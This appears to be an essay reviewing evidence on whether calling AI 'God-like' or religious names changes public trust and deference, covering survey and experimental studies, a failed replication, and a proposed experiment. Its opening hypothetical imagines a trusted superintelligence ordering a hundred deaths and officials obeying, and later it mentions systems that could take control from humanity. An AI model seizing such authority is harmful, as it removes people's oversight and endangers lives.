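In one of Uyar's examples, people trust a pocket calculator to multiply two five-digit numbers without checking the answer, even if the calculator cost a dollar and has no brand name. A superintelligence could earn the same trust in almost every field. Suppose it prevents a war and ends a famine. People give it more authority, and they trust it even more when it succeeds again. Politicians find it convenient to let it make their hardest decisions. One day it names a hundred people who must die tomorrow for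 the good of future generations, and officials assume it knows something they don't.

Uyar calls this a "technocratic theocracy". It resembles a theocracy because people obey a power whose reasons they can't understand, and a technocracy because scientists and engineers stand between that power and everyone else.

Uyar offers no data, and the calculator example doesn't support the religious part of the argument. People trust calculators because calculators have a long record of being right, and nobody thinks of them as gods. In Uyar's story, too, the machine's success causes the obedience. If that is correct, calling the machine "advanced software" would not make people less obedient. Uyar proposes teaching critical thinking, making AI systems transparent and preventing any one company from monopolising the technology, which fits this reading because none of these remedies requires people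 to change their vocabulary.

Success doesn't always bring obedience. British voters removed Winston Churchill from office in July 1945, about two months after victory in Europe. Believers also argue with their gods. In the Book of Genesis, Abraham bargains with God until ten righteous people, rather than fifty, would be enough to save Sodom.

Religious wording matters only if it influences people beyond what the system's track record does. Suppose two people use the same system and have seen it succeed equally often, but only one has heard it called God-like. If that person checks its answers less often, the wording has had an effect.

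### Warnings that sound religious

Hogarth chose "God-like AI" to convey the enormity of what companies were building. A blander name can also mislead people. If a system could take control from humanity, calling it "advanced software" would leave out the most important fact about it.

Strong words can be specific. In 2020 the US National Hurricane Center warned that Hurricane Laura would bring an "unsurvivable" storm surge of up to 20 feet, and it named the stretch of coast, so residents could tell whether the warning applied to them. "God-like AI" frightens people without giving them comparable detail. The defence of strong language therefore gives little support to this phrase unless the writer also says what the system could do.

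Calling a warning religious doesn't show that it's false. In his earlier post about superintelligence, Newport imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference giving an hour-long talk on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why the speaker thought anyone could clone one. Newport complained that some people in AI safety take superintelligence as "an article of faith" and have an evangelical conviction that "AI gods" will soon arrive.

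The safety researcher who replied to that post changed the example. Suppose tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, almost everyone agreed it was possible in theory, and some of the field's founders warned that it could lead to human extinction. In that case, the researcher argued, someone should be giving talks about fences. The researcher added that people move a space heater away from the curtains without waiting for proof that it will start a fire.

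The researcher seems right that people should plan for a serious danger before they are sure of it, and Newport is right to ask how anyone would build superintelligence. Neither point depends on how devout the believers sound. If a street preacher shouts that the dam above a town is about to burst, the town should send an engineer to look at it. If he has predicted the same flood every year for thirty years, the inspection is less urgent. The preacher's record matters more than his tone, which is why O'Sullivan's point about decades of missed forecasts is stronger than his comparisons with prophecy.

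### Experiments that change a label

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the name of a decision-making system changes what people think of it. In two studies, with 397 and 622 people according to an early version of the paper from 2021, the name affected how laypeople saw the systems, including how complex they thought them. According to *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, "AI" made a system seem more complex than names such as "algorithm", "computer" or "decision support system" did.

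A system can seem complex without seeming trustworthy, and many people would trust a mercury thermometer over a complicated gadget they don't understand. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* suggests that names may also affect preferences, citing two earlier studies of software that recommends which job applicants to accept. People preferred a human manager in the study that called the software an "algorithm", but preferred the software in the study that called it "AI". Separate studies can differ in many ways besides the name, so this is much weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns names at random.

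*What's in a name? A comparison of attitudes towards artificial intelligence (AI) versus augmented human intelligence (AHI)* reports a randomised comparison in which 93 staff in a regional health system answered six questions about software that supports medical decisions. Some questionnaires called the software "artificial intelligence", and others called it "augmented human intelligence", which suggests that it helps people rather than replacing them. On a 5-point scale, the average answers differed by only 0.04 to 0.22 points, which could easily have happened by chance.

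The survey was too small to rule out a modest effect. It had a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points, which implies a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. The measured difference of 0.22 points could therefore reflect a true difference of zero or of 0.6. The staff were also judging a system their employer was introducing, so they may have known enough about it to ignore the name.

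These studies all test something related to the disputed phrases, not the phrases themselves. Changing "algorithm" to "AI" swaps one ordinary technical term for another, while "God-like" makes an extraordinary claim about power and may offend some readers. The studies also involved modest systems that already exist, and people may rely more on a label when they have to imagine a machine that nobody has built.

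### Thoughts of God and advice from machines

The phrase "God-like AI" might affect readers simply by making them think of God. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in total. When people were thinking about God, they were more willing to consider recommendations from AI and relied less on recommendations from humans. The choices ranged from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures.

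Karataş and Cutright concluded that thinking about God makes people feel small and then reminds them that humans make mistakes, so human advice loses some of its appeal. They also looked at the use of robo-advisors, or automated investment advisors, in financial data from 21 countries, with a sample of 53,563. They thought the pattern supported their experiments, but these data can't rule out that other differences between users and non-users explain it.

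Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) couldn't reproduce the main result. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, they closely replicated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online, and the effect wasn't statistically different from zero. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists this one as a failure and gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four experiments. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than 0.1% of the differences between people.

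In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) gave two possible reasons for the difference: how well participants followed the instructions meant to make them think about God, and what they already thought of AI. Either could matter, since a participant who skips the writing task won't be thinking about God, and attitudes to AI have changed quickly. But Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments and acknowledged that they couldn't explain why the results differed. It isn't safe to assume that thinking about God makes people trust AI until someone shows that the effect returns under stated conditions.

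Even the original result wouldn't show that calling an AI god-like makes people trust it. The participants thought about God, but nobody told them the AI resembled God. Karataş and Cutright considered whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the same way God does, but their fifth study didn't support this explanation. Of everything they tested, this explanation is the closest to the idea that a machine gains authority by resembling a deity.

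*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, matched by field. Reading about AI reduced religious conviction. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature. They reasonably decided against prompting participants to think of automation as "God-like", because the prompt might have affected the answers about religion that they were trying to measure. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of the phrase.

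### Religious people who consult chatbots

If religious habits encourage people to defer to machines, religious people might ask AI for moral advice more often. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. People who reported praying and attending services more often also reported seeking moral advice from chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second. At the higher correlation, religious practice accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in how often people sought this advice.

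The main reason seems to be that religious people ask for more moral advice in general. Zheng and colleagues also asked about 13 sources of advice that were neither religious nor AI. After accounting for how often people used those sources, how much moral authority they gave chatbots, and several other traits, the researchers found that the link between religious practice and chatbot use was too small to distinguish from zero in the first survey. In the second, it shrank to less than a third of its original size.

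As Uyar would expect, people who regarded chatbots as trusted moral authorities consulted them more. But general respect for authority and a tendency to see chatbots as human-like each explained almost nothing in the model. In the second survey, religious practice no longer predicted how much authority people gave chatbots once the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

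These surveys can't show that religion causes anyone to consult a chatbot, and they didn't vary the description of AI. People may also ask for advice without following it. Someone who consults a chatbot, a sister and a neighbour about the same problem may be less likely to follow any one of them blindly.

Zheng and colleagues also mention a case where a religious title seems to have made people trust a machine less. The website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" and removed its clerical title within two days, after a public backlash. Users inclined to defer to anything with a sacred title would have welcomed it. A devout reader may likewise see "God-like AI" as blasphemy instead of a recommendation.

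### Religious words that people choose themselves

The public already uses religious language about software, often as a joke. In *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied tweets by people who used that phrase when they felt lucky, for instance because a platform had shown their work to a large audience. She took the tweets as a sign that people think about AI in implicitly religious ways. That may be true of some of them, but people who say "thank heaven" aren't necessarily religious, and the tweets don't show whether their writers would follow an algorithm's advice.

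Over a year, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for a metaphor for AI and sorted more than 12,000 responses into 20 common types. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI sound, predicted about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted it. These results help us understand how people think about AI, but they can't show that metaphors create trust, because someone who already trusts AI will probably choose a flattering one.

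### An experiment that would test the phrases

A direct test would randomly assign people to read about the same future system under one of three names: "advanced AI", "superintelligence" or "God-like AI". Half of each group would also read a detailed list of what the system can and can't do. If the name affected only readers without the list, they would just be using it to guess the system's abilities. If it also affected readers with the list, the name would have an effect beyond the information it conveys.

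This design has six groups. Most psychologists would call a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 9,420 altogether. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had more participants than that in total, so the cost wouldn't be unusual.

To test O'Sullivan's claim, the researchers could ask participants how likely somebody is to build the system by 2040, and whether governments could prevent it if they wanted to. To test Uyar's, they should measure what people do as well as what they say. Participants could answer 20 factual questions, see the system's suggestions, five of them wrong, and then decide whether to change their answers. If people followed 30 percent of the wrong suggestions when the system was called "advanced AI" but 40 percent when it was called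 "God-like AI", the phrase would have made them more deferential.

The researchers should also ask participants about religion, because an average could hide opposite reactions. If "God-like" raised trust by 0.3 points among half of the participants and lowered it by 0.3 points among the other half, the average effect would be zero even though the phrase had affected everyone. The question about religion should come at the end, so that it doesn't make everyone think about God beforehand.

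Newport's claim is about developers, so testing it requires different participants. Researchers could show AI engineers the same plan for a risky experiment, with the same safeguards, and ask whether they would approve it. Some would read that the experiment was a step towards superintelligence, and others that it would improve a coding product. Engineers might be more careful in a study than they are under pressure at work, but a large difference between the groups would still support Newport.

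None of this would show how words affect funding or laws over several years. Trump's renaming of AI might provide some evidence. If the Securities and Exchange Commission does require the term "super intelligence", many companies will have to rename their technology on a known date without changing it, and researchers could compare how investors respond before and after. The results would be hard to interpret, because some investors would be reacting to Trump, and all of them would soon learn that companies had to use the term.
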